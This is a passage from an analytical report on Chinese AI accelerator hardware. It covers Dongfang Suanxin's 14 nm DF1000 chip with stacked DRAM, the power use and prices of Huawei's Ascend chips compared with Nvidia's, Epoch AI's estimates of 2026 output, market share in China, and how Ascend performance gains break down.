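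Sugon, a server maker and the largest shareholder in Hygon, has shown the biggest system outside Huawei. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes the Sugon 8000 as able to support more than 100,000 domestic cards and to run both AI models and high-precision scientific calculations. The 100,000 figure is the system's capacity, and Sugon may have installed fewer cards. The system is a cluster of many supernodes, so most pairs of cards lack the fast links found within a single supernode.

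### How bonding shortens the path to memory

Wei's proposal avoids both the queue for SMIC's 7 nm process and the HBM shortage. In the November 2025 speech, he suggested placing 18 nm DRAM directly on 14 nm logic and joining them by hybrid bonding, the method Huawei uses for LogicFolding. The arithmetic stays in the logic die, so "near-memory computing", the term Wei's company uses, is more accurate than the translation's "processing-in-memory".

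In an accelerator with HBM, data travels down the memory stack, several millimetres along the interposer, and then across the compute die to the core that needs it, which may be another 10 mm away.

With bonded DRAM, data can move straight down from the memory above a core into that core's buffer, a distance of well under a tenth of a millimetre. This helps most when each core's data is stored directly above it, because data stored above another core still has to cross the die.

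The wires can also be slower because there are so many of them. A bandwidth of 6.4 TB/s is 51.2 trillion bits per second. At HBM3's full speed, this would require 8,000 data connections, each with a fast transmitter and receiver. At only 1 billion bits per second per wire, it would require 51,200 connections, but at the pad pitch of Huawei's Kirin chip these would take up little more than 0.1 mm². Simple circuits can drive such slow, short wires, which saves area and energy.

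Mujtaba (2026) reports in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* that Wei's company, Dongfang Suanxin, says stacking gives it ten times as many vertical connections and five times the bandwidth for the same memory capacity. On those figures, each connection carries half as much data as before, which fits using more and slower wires.

The American company d-Matrix is pursuing a related design, Raptor, with custom DRAM and 4 nm logic from TSMC. Its connections are 36 micrometres apart, so it doesn't need bonding nearly as fine as Huawei's. Digital Citizen's *d Matrix Raptor 3D DRAM Targets 100 TB/s Bandwidth* gives a target of 0.37 picojoules per bit. At that rate, moving 6.4 TB/s would take about 19 watts, compared with 41 to 72 watts over side-by-side links at 0.8 to 1.4 picojoules per bit. HotHardware points out that Raptor's figures are specifications and projections,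 apparently not yet backed by a live demonstration.

### From Wei's proposal to a working chip

Wei said in the speech that his design could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4 nm chips, use 85 per cent less energy than traditional architectures and cost 57 per cent as much. He gave no measurements and did not define "traditional architectures". TrendForce (2025) reports a weaker claim, that the design "could approach" Nvidia's chips. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* mentions 120 TFLOPS, which would be about an eighth of the H100's speed if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic.

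The energy claim is hard to accept for all workloads. If the saving comes from shorter data paths, moving data must have used at least 85 per cent of the original energy. That might be true of decode with very few users, but it is very unlikely in training or prefill. Arithmetic also takes more energy on 14 nm transistors than on newer ones.

Tom's Hardware wrote at the time that there was no evidence such a chip existed. Dongfang Suanxin, founded in 2024 and headed by Wei, unveiled one in July 2026. The company says its supply chain is entirely domestic (Cao, 2026, *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls*). Its first large chip, the DF1000, is rated at 520 TFLOPS in BF16 (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia’s future challenger?*).

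| | DF1000 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic process | 14 nm | SMIC N+3 (likely) | TSMC 4 nm class | TSMC 4 nm class |
| Peak speed at BF16 (TFLOPS) | 520 | 547 | 989 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.4 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Operations per byte at peak | 81 | 137 | 295 | 206 |

The company's stand at the Shanghai conference carried the slogan "14nm≈4nm", according to 东方财富网's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026). The slogan is fair for memory bandwidth, where the DF1000 beats both Nvidia chips, but the DF1000 has little more than half their arithmetic speed. It compares better with Huawei's 950DT, which is only 5 per cent faster at BF16 despite using a much denser process. However, the 950DT gets faster with shorter number formats, while the announced DF1000 specifications cover only BF16.

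All these figures are ratings, and nobody appears to have published a benchmark of the DF1000 on a real model. Its availability is also uncertain. Chen reports that the company expected to start shipping by the end of 2026, but 东方财富网 quotes staff saying in July that volume deliveries had already begun. Chen's date is probably more reliable because it comes from the launch announcement rather than a conversation at a trade stand.

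Two other Chinese companies have working chips with stacked DRAM. Guangyu Xinchen says its TC1000 series has moved from testing to mass-production deployment in edge devices, which run AI outside data centres (Hsiao, 2026, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*). Qianhe Yibang announced in August that its chip with four DRAM layers had come back from the factory and powered on (雷峰网, *谦合益邦打造全球首款4层3D DRAM存算一体芯片*), an early milestone that does not show how well the chip performs.

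### Which workloads gain

Decode gains the most. With 16-bit weights, a chip performs one operation per byte read for each user it serves, so the DF1000 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 81 users, the 950DT at 137 and the H100 at 295. With fewer than 81 users, the DF1000 could produce tokens up to 60 per cent faster than the 950DT if the model fits in its memory.

Prefill gains almost nothing. The DF1000 would need at least 2.2 seconds at its BF16 speed to read an 8,000-token prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model, and the 950DT about 1.1 seconds at FP8. Training, like prefill, needs a lot of arithmetic. China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) describes the company's next-generation chip as its training chip. It also quotes Wei as saying that the current chip is for training, but this is probably a mistranslation.

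Edge devices suit older nodes especially well. They usually serve one user with a small model, so memory bandwidth limits their speed, and they don't need much memory or power.

Wei calls the second part of his design software-defined computing. Chen describes it as changing the chip's computing and data-flow resources to suit each workload. Different areas of the chip can carry out successive steps at the same time, passing results directly to each other, and the same units can switch roles later. This could raise utilisation, which would matter more than usual on a process with so few transistors, but it also makes compilation harder. The company promises an open software stack that works with common AI frameworks, according to Electronics For You's *AI Chip Targets High-End Accelerators*, but the stack is starting years behind CANN.

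### Limits in capacity, heat and arithmetic density

TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) gives no memory capacity, power or die area for the DF1000. Memory capacity may be the chip's weakest point, because the DRAM has to fit over the logic. One layer of an HBM3E stack holds 3 GB in about 110 mm². At that density, a layer covering 800 mm² would hold around 22 GB, and 18 nm DRAM would probably hold less. A 70 GB model would need at least four layers, or four single-layer chips. The 950DT has 144 GB because its memory sits beside the compute dies and can be stacked many layers high.

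However, the four chips together could read the 70 GB in less than 3 milliseconds, compared with 17.5 for one 950DT. The operator would then depend on the links between chips, which Dongfang Suanxin rates at 900 GB/s.

Heat is a greater problem for DRAM than for logic because DRAM stores each bit as a charge that leaks faster when the memory is warm. Memory makers typically double the refresh rate above 85°C and don't guarantee standard parts above about 95°C. A busy logic die can easily reach these temperatures. D-Matrix puts its logic on top, next to the cooler, but the memory still touches the hot die.

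The 14 nm logic adds to the heat. Huawei rated its first Ascend 910, made on TSMC's 7 nm process, at 310 watts for 256 TFLOPS. At the same efficiency, 520 TFLOPS would take about 630 watts, and 14 nm transistors need considerably more energy per operation. Dongfang Suanxin would have to save a lot of power elsewhere, for example by running more arithmetic units at a lower voltage.

The Cube unit in the 2019 Ascend delivered 8 TFLOPS in 1.9 mm², so the DF1000's rated 520 TFLOPS would take 65 of them, or about 124 mm². A typical 14 nm process has roughly a third of the Ascend process's transistor density, so the matrix arithmetic alone would need around 400 mm². The DF1000's rating is therefore possible with one very large die or several smaller ones, but a 14 nm process leaves much less room for growth than a denser one would.

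The roadmap nevertheless calls for rapid performance gains. TrendForce reports that the DF2000 should double the DF1000's performance and beat the H200, with a launch in the fourth quarter of 2026. The DF3000 should double performance again in late 2027 to compete with Nvidia's B300. China Daily expects only the tape-out, the end of the design work, by the end of 2026. Chips usually take many months to go from tape-out to volume sales, so a launch this year would probably come well before the chip sells in volume.

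Wei concedes that stacking more layers often lowers yields and that limited access to advanced processes ultimately caps performance. His design is also still affected by the October 2022 export controls, which restrict equipment for making logic at 16/14 nm or below and DRAM at 18 nm or below. Its logic and DRAM both fall just within those limits. Chinese factories can already make both, but they still face restrictions when they buy foreign machines to expand production.

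### What depends on Huawei

Multi-die packages, memory chosen for its availability, and supernodes that make up for weaker chips each appear at more than one Chinese company. These companies use very different architectures, which suggests that limits on transistors and memory drive the choices more than company preferences do. Multi-die packages and supernodes are also standard at Nvidia and AMD, so neither is a specifically Chinese response to export controls.

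Huawei differs most from other Chinese designers in networking. It designs its own protocol, switch chips, CPUs and optical modules, and it has decades of experience in telecommunications equipment. Other Chinese designers usually need partners for some of these. Biren has worked with the optics company Lightelligence and the telecommunications company ZTE on optical supernodes. Lenovo sells a common platform for different makers' CPUs and GPUs, which spreads development costs but makes it harder to tune the whole machine around one chip. Hygon, which makes processors, and Sugon, which makes systems, are closely linked and come closest to Huawei's arrangement.

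Size helps Huawei in other ways too. It can try LogicFolding in its high-priced phones years before an accelerator needs it, and it can order custom memory in quantities that few Chinese customers could match. Alibaba and Baidu run large cloud services and can tune their chips for their own models. Dongfang Suanxin has none of these advantages, which may explain why it is taking the greater technical risk of building an accelerator on 14 nm logic.

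## Power, price and total output

Huawei can match the peak speed of Nvidia's systems by using more chips, but each operation then takes more than twice as much electricity and costs more. China has enough cheap electricity to tolerate the extra power use. Total output is the bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes that year.

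### Power for the same arithmetic

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues compared a full CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. The table gives their original figures, taken from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. One watt per TFLOPS equals one picojoule per operation.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at BF16 (PFLOPS) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
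| HBM capacity (TB) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
| Total power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Energy per operation at peak (picojoules) | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |
| Power per TB/s of memory bandwidth (W) | 252 | 455 | 1.8 |

The current version of the article by Patel and colleagues gives slightly worse ratios for Huawei, 4.1 for total power and 2.5 for energy per operation. The first ratio implies a total power of about 595 kilowatts.

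Each 910C uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the CPUs and the network, and each Nvidia GPU about 2. The 910C uses almost three quarters as much power as the Nvidia GPU but does less than a third of the arithmetic. Optical links account for little of this difference in efficiency. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical modules in CloudMatrix, which at an assumed 6 watts each would draw 41 kilowatts, or 7 per cent of the total.

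The difference is smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth. In the DeepSeek-R1 test, each 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second in decode, or 0.75 joules per token at 1.46 kilowatts. The H100 produced 2,172 tokens per second. If it accounts for 1.3 kilowatts of its server's power, it used about 0.6 joules per token, a fifth less than the 910C.

So far, Huawei's newer Ascend 950 can be compared with Nvidia's chips only by published specifications. The table compares the Atlas 350, a 950PR card, with three Nvidia products at their rated speeds and maximum power. The Atlas 350 figures come from Lockwood.

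| | FP8 (TFLOPS) | Power (W) | TFLOPS per watt | Memory bandwidth per watt (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 350 | 804 | 600 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 400 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 700 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Blackwell GPU in the GB200 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 4.2 | 6.7 |

The Atlas 350 has less than half the H100's arithmetic per watt and less than a third of Blackwell's, but almost twice the H20's. The H20 has more than four times the Atlas 350's memory bandwidth per watt, though, so it should use much less energy in decode, which is not the 950PR's main purpose.

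Nvidia's efficiency is also improving quickly. According to SemiAnalysis, the newer Rubin GPU is about 3.5 times as fast at FP8 as the GB200's GPU. Even if Rubin drew twice as much power, it would deliver about 7 TFLOPS per watt, more than five times as much as the Atlas 350. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that early samples of the Rubin rack produced 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as the GB200 rack in a test with DeepSeek-R1.

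### China's electricity supply

Patel and colleagues argue that silicon, rather than power, limits AI in China. They say that since 2011 China has added generating capacity equal to that of the whole US grid. A designer with plenty of electricity can use less efficient chips and long optical links between racks.

Electricity costs little compared with the hardware. Running at full power all year, CloudMatrix would use about 4.9 million kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 0.4 yuan (about 6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, that would cost roughly $290,000, or 3.6 per cent of the system's reported price of $8.2 million. A machine with the same peak speed and the GB200's efficiency would draw 242 kilowatts, so CloudMatrix's lower efficiency would add about $170,000 a year to the operator's electricity bill.

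Huawei's Ascend chips would draw little power relative to China's generating capacity, which is more than 3,000 gigawatts. If each of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 needed as much power as a 910C in CloudMatrix, together they would draw 2.2 gigawatts. To match Nvidia's 2026 output with the same mix of chips, Huawei would have to make about 39 million of them, which would draw 57 gigawatts, or under 2 per cent of the country's capacity.

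Power is a tighter limit at a single site. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that a 400-megawatt data centre would have about 312 megawatts left for AI systems after powering cooling, storage and ordinary processors. That is enough for 2,154 Nvidia GB200 racks or 520 Huawei CloudMatrix systems. At peak, the Nvidia racks would deliver about 388,000 PFLOPS and the Huawei systems about 156,000.

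Those 520 systems would contain almost exactly 200,000 chips, which HiSilicon's Liao Heng considers a fairly conservative load for one Chinese site. A company that wants more computing power for a single training run has to build a larger grid connection or link several sites, and links between sites are slower than those inside a supernode. Cheap electricity does not help with heat either, because a chip that reaches its temperature limit has to slow down.

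### What the systems and cards cost

Lockwood gives the price of a CloudMatrix 384 as $8.2 million, and TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, gives $8 million. At $8.2 million, the system costs about $21,000 per 910C, including the servers and network. A common estimate for Nvidia's GB200 rack is about $3 million. At these prices, CloudMatrix costs about $27,000 per PFLOPS at BF16, compared with about $17,000 for the Nvidia rack. CloudMatrix is cheaper per terabyte of HBM, at about $167,000 compared with $217,000.

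For the newer chips, Epoch AI compares the Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300, a later version of Blackwell. It assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and roughly $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, and the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar.

Huawei's actual prices now exceed that assumption. A 950DT card cost $37,255 in September 2026, by Reuters' conversion, and even two months earlier it cost about $25,000 or more. The table repeats Epoch AI's calculation with the newer price and adds the Atlas 350 at 80,000 yuan.

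| | Price | FP4 speed per dollar (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, Epoch AI's assumption | $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 950DT, September 2026 | $37,255 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Atlas 350, September 2026 | about $11,900 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| B300, Epoch AI's estimate | $40,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

At the September price, the B300 delivers more than six times as much FP4 speed per dollar as the 950DT, and the two chips no longer tie on bandwidth per dollar. FP4 is the least favourable format for Huawei because Nvidia gave the B300 extra FP4 hardware. In FP8, the B300 reaches only about 5 PFLOPS, so its speed per dollar is about 4.5 times that of the 950DT.

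Chinese buyers do not really have the choice these ratios describe, because they cannot legally import the B300 and a smuggled one would probably cost more than $40,000.

The 950PR has also become more expensive. In March, Reuters' *Huawei’s new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026) gave an expected price of 50,000 yuan, or about 70,000 for a version with faster HBM. If that version was the 950DT, its price had more than tripled by September. The Information reported a 20 per cent rise for the 950PR within weeks, after Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's chips. Even the older 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. Reuters' sources blame the cost of HBM, which Chinese companies buy on the grey market for several times the price elsewhere. That explanation fits the 950DT best. The 950PR probably has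 no HBM, so its price more likely rose because of strong demand and the general shortage of memory.

Buyers may still find these prices worth paying. By DeepSeek's figures, a 950DT brings in 117.9 yuan an hour, so a card that stayed that busy would earn 250,000 yuan in about 88 days. Servers, network and staff cost extra, and few operators have DeepSeek's traffic or software. Electricity adds little, since even 1.5 kilowatts costs only 0.6 yuan an hour at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

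### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output mainly from its memory supply, in four steps:

1. It estimates how much memory Huawei gets from each source.
2. It assigns that memory to the chip whose design it fits. Old HBM2E stacks, for example, go to the 910C.
3. It divides each supply by the memory in one chip and allows for losses in packaging.
4. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. For most chips it divides the FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The 910C has no FP8, so for that chip it uses FP16 speeds instead.

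The 950PR is an exception, because Epoch AI takes its figure for that chip from Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 units. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the chips' ratings and add up to Epoch AI's published total.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
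| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with nearly seven times the computing power, for 26 times the total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6 per cent. Chips with foreign memory account for 43 per cent of Huawei's output in H100-equivalents, and most of that memory comes from the stockpile, which is nearly used up.

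The estimate may be too high. The total adds up only if every 950PR counts as 1 PFLOPS at FP8, but the versions on sale deliver 804 or 919 TFLOPS. If all 750,000 were the slower version, the total would fall by about 75,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's Eric Xu also said in September that not many 950PRs had reached the market, so most of the planned 750,000 would have to ship late in the year. The 950DT comes later still, but without any 950DTs Huawei would still have made 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.1 per cent of Nvidia's output instead of 3.8.

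Other estimates differ mainly in what they count. The Wall Street Journal, which Epoch AI cites, also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* summarises a September 2025 Bloomberg report that gives up to 1.6 million dies for the same year. The 910C and the 950 each need two compute dies, so 1.6 million dies make only 800,000 chips, of which 600,000 were to be 910Cs.

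Actual shipments suggest that Bloomberg's figure was too low. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). If each had two compute dies, Huawei used more than 1.1 million dies in six months. To reach Epoch AI's total, it would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half.

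But the IDC count is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's mix of chips. Reuters' sources expected full-scale shipments of the 950PR only in the second half, and Epoch AI allows for just 430,000 910Cs in the whole year. Huawei may have made some of the 572,000 chips in 2025 and shipped them later, and IDC may also count smaller Ascend models.

### How much of the gap comes from memory

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. This excludes the 950PR, the stockpile and smuggled memory, which leaves only the 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Nvidia's output is then almost 200 times Huawei's. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors:

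output gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte

Usable HBM is the memory that ends up in working accelerators. It depends on how many DRAM wafers go to HBM and how many good stacks each wafer yields. Compute per gigabyte is a chip's computing power divided by its memory capacity.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips for 2026 have 73 times as much total memory as Huawei's and 2.7 times as much computing power per terabyte of memory. A simple calculation gives similar ratios. Huawei's 240,000 chips have 96 GB each, or 23 million GB in total. Nvidia's 5.9 million B300 and Rubin chips have 288 GB each, or 1.7 billion GB in total, about 74 times as much. Nvidia's chips provide about 13.5 H100-equivalents per terabyte and Huawei's 950DT about 5.3, a ratio of 2.6.

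| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026 the lack of HBM accounts for most of the gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. By 2028 CXMT and XMC should be making much more HBM, and Huawei's output would rise to about 1 million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's would approach 100 million. Even if Huawei then had as much HBM as Nvidia, it would have only a ninth of Nvidia's computing power.

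Part of the change from 2.7 to 9 comes from how much memory each company puts on a chip. The 950DT has 2 PFLOPS at FP4 for 96 GB. The Ascend 960 is due to have 4 PFLOPS for 288 GB, so Huawei's compute per gigabyte falls by a third. More memory lets the 960 hold larger models and serve more users, but Huawei can make fewer chips from the same memory supply. Nvidia's compute per gigabyte is rising. Epoch AI models Nvidia's 2028 chip, Rubin Ultra, with 38 PFLOPS and 256 GB.

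Nvidia originally planned about 1 TB of HBM per Rubin Ultra chip. If it went back to that, the same amount of HBM would supply only a quarter as many chips, and the gap in total compute would shrink to roughly 25 times. The gap in usable HBM would stay the same. The 2028 figure depends on a design decision that Nvidia may still change.

The model has other uncertain inputs:

- Epoch AI's end-of-year rates for CXMT and its five-month delay from wafer to finished chip together cut Huawei's domestic output in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.
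- It assumes that Nvidia gets 52 per cent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
- It assumes that HBM limits Huawei more than dies or packaging do. If that is wrong, its figures for Huawei are upper limits. According to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), Huawei's Richard Yu has said that China lacks the advanced chip capacity to supply both phones and AI.
- H100-equivalents ignore memory, networks and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is further behind than its peak speeds suggest.

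If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times from 2026 to 2028, even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

Smuggling HBM could reduce the gap with Nvidia but would probably not close it. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, it could make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even at a very low price of $15 per GB, that memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

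In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. The estimate is rough because Huawei has not published specifications for the Ascend 980, the chip it would be making by then.

### Demand and market share in China

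界面新闻's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* (2026) reports that Huawei's Xu Zhijun told journalists the supply of Ascends falls far short of demand in China, so Huawei has no plans for a full expansion abroad. He urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. He expects supply and demand for AI hardware to balance worldwide around 2029, and perhaps a little later in China.

The price rises support Xu's account, though a company has good reason to describe its products as sold out. Liang (2026) also supports it in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, but adds that domestic chips still cannot fully replace Nvidia's H200. Demand was weaker before 2026. Reuters reported in March that Huawei had struggled to persuade China's big private technology companies to buy the 910C in large numbers. They were more interested in the 950PR, which responds faster and works better with software written for Nvidia's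 chips. In April, Reuters reported another surge in demand after DeepSeek released V4.

Xu also said that, based on the data available to Huawei, Ascend has probably overtaken Nvidia in China. He acknowledged that Nvidia's share is hard to measure and gave no figures. IDC still ranked Nvidia ahead in the first half of 2026, as the table shows.

| Supplier | Accelerators shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Share |
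|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | – | 7% |
| Cambricon | – | 5% |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | – | 4% |
| Hygon | – | 3% |

Both could be right, because Xu was speaking in September. Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44 per cent from a year earlier, while Huawei's had risen from just over 300,000. If those trends continued, Huawei would have passed Nvidia in the third quarter.

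Hardly any H200s had reached China by July, so most of the 678,000 Nvidia chips IDC counted must have been other products. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC does not specify which products these were or say whether they include the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China.

Each company's share of computing power depends heavily on which models Nvidia's chips are. At Epoch AI's average for 2026, Huawei's 572,000 chips equal about 340,000 H100s. Nvidia's chips would equal about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, and about 1.7 million if they were all B300s.

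## How much performance came from design and packaging

The Ascend 950DT performs nearly eight times as many operations per second as the original Ascend 910 of 2019 when each chip uses its shortest floating-point format, although the 950DT's transistors are hardly denser. Shorter number formats account for most of that gain, and extra silicon accounts for most of the rest. Nvidia has used the same methods on better transistors. According to TechInsights, the first Ascend 910 came within 20 per cent of the peak FP16 speed of Nvidia's A100. The 950DT reaches less than a quarter of the B300's peak FP16 speed.

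The factors in a chip's speed multiply, so a logarithmic scale is the fairest way to divide up a gain:

share of one factor = log(factor) ÷ log(total gain)

On this scale, two successive doublings each count as half of a fourfold gain.

### From the Ascend 910 to the 950DT

The original 910 had a 456 mm² compute die and delivered 256 TFLOPS at FP16, according to the 2019 slides by Liao and colleagues. The 950DT has about 800 mm² of compute dies and a peak of 547 TFLOPS. Throughput therefore rose 2.14-fold and compute die area 1.75-fold, so factors other than area account for a 1.22-fold gain. Both areas exclude the separate I/O dies.

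Density explains little of that remainder. TSMC advertised N7+, the process it used for the 910, as 15 to 20 per cent denser than its first 7 nm process, which had about 91 MTr/mm². That makes SMIC's N+3, at 113 MTr/mm², only 4 to 8 per cent denser than N7+.

No laboratory has published measurements of the 950, so two of these inputs, die area and process, are uncertain. If Epoch AI's estimate of 400 mm² per die is off by up to 10 per cent, the remainder could be between 1.11 and 1.35. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 is unsuitable for data-centre chips because they are much larger than phone chips and would have low yields. Huawei's smaller dies reduce that problem, but each is still almost three times the size of the Kirin 9030. If SMIC makes them on N+2 instead, density has fallen since 2019, and clock and design must have contributed a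 factor of about 1.4.

The choice of ratings matters even more.

| 950DT (TFLOPS at FP16) | Ascend 910 (TFLOPS at FP16) | Gain | Gain per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 547, fastest version | 256, standard rating | 2.14 | 1.22 |
| 487, fastest version, Cube units only | 256, standard rating | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 486, version in the Atlas 950 rack | 256, standard rating | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 547, fastest version | 340, fastest model, with vector units | 1.61 | 0.92 |

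Huawei counted only the Cube units in 2019 but now counts the vector units too. CSET also found a faster model of the 910, rated at 320 TFLOPS, and calculates that it would reach 340 if the vector units were counted. Huawei lists 31.1 PFLOPS for an Atlas 950 rack of 64 chips, or 486 TFLOPS each, which is below the 950DT's top rating. Depending on which ratings are compared, the change in FP16 speed per square millimetre over seven years was anywhere from an 8 per cent fall to a 22 per cent rise.

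The chip got faster mainly because its clock rose from 1.0 to about 1.65 GHz, so area is also a poor explanation for the speedup. Huawei raised the number of cores only from 32 to 36, and each Cube unit still performs 8,192 FP16 operations per cycle. The extra cores contribute a factor of 1.13, the higher clock 1.65 and the inclusion of the vector units 1.12, which multiply to about 2.1.

Most of the additional 344 mm² therefore went to features that add little to peak FP16 speed. The 32 cores took up 182 mm² in 2019, so four more of the same size would need only 23 mm². Enlarging the L2 cache from 32 to 128 MB takes about 30 mm² at the density Ahmad and Wagner measured for the Kirin 9030's system-level cache. The faster vector units might take another 100 mm² if their area grew in proportion to their speed. The rest presumably went to the low-precision formats, the SIMT hardware, the link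 between the dies and faster memory connections.

The higher clock also increased power use. The accelerator card with the original 910 used up to 350 watts and delivered 0.73 TFLOPS per watt at FP16. The Atlas 350, with its 600-watt limit, delivers 0.71. Whole systems are similar. Huawei's 2019 server delivered about 2 PFLOPS from 6 kilowatts, or 0.34 TFLOPS per watt, and the Atlas 950 rack delivers 0.31 TFLOPS per watt at about 100 kilowatts. These figures use power ratings, not measurements, but they show no sign of improvement in FP16 efficiency. Huawei made its chips faster at FP16 mainly by using more silicon and more electricity.

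Using shorter numbers helped much more. The 950DT's FP4 peak of 2,007 TFLOPS is 3.7 times its own FP16 peak and 7.8 times the standard 910's FP16 peak. On the logarithmic scale, the switch to FP4 accounts for 63 per cent of that 7.8-fold gain, area for 27 per cent and everything else for 10 per cent. Only work that tolerates 4-bit arithmetic benefits from FP4, which excludes most training. The 910 could also already double its speed to 512 trillion operations per second by using 8-bit integers, and at 8 bits the 950DT is only twice as fast.

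### What the roadmap requires

Xu's 2025 roadmap quadruples peak FP4 speed, from 2 PFLOPS for the Ascend 950 to 8 for the 970. The move from N+3 to N+4, which comes between the 960 and the 970, should increase density by only about 20 per cent, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come from other sources. On a logarithmic scale, density supplies 13 per cent of the planned gain.

Shorter number formats cannot provide the rest of the gain, because Xu promises the same fourfold increase at FP8. Huawei's new HiF4 format makes 4-bit arithmetic more accurate but no faster. The gain therefore has to come from more silicon, a higher clock speed or better cores. If the clock speed rose by 20 per cent, the 970 would need about 2,200 mm² of compute dies instead of 2,700 mm².

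Power may be a tighter constraint than chip area. At the Atlas 350's efficiency, a chip with 8 PFLOPS at FP4 would draw about 3,100 watts, more than two and a half times as much as the Blackwell GPU in Nvidia's GB200. Transistors made on N+4 should use somewhat less energy. Lowering the voltage would save more but also slow the clock.

A later process could increase density's share of the gain. Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+5 with 163.6 MTr/mm², which would move the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. They expect it to be much more expensive than a comparable process made with EUV. Epoch AI does not expect the 970 to use N+5, but if it did, density would supply 26 per cent of the fourfold gain and leave a factor of 2.8 to other sources.

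All of these are targets. Xu said in 2025 that Huawei was still working out some of the 970's specifications. After the September 2026 announcements, Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the numbers still needed a datasheet to confirm them.

### Splitting the gap to Nvidia

Nvidia's B300 has a peak of 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4, 6.75 times as much as the 950DT. Its two compute dies are each close to the maximum size and total about 1,700 mm². TSMC makes them on an improved version of its 5 nm process, which has roughly 138 million transistors per mm². The B300's FP16 speed in the table is an estimate based on earlier Nvidia chips, which run FP16 at half their FP8 speed.

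| Format | B300 (PFLOPS) | 950DT (PFLOPS) | Gap | Area | Density | Remainder |
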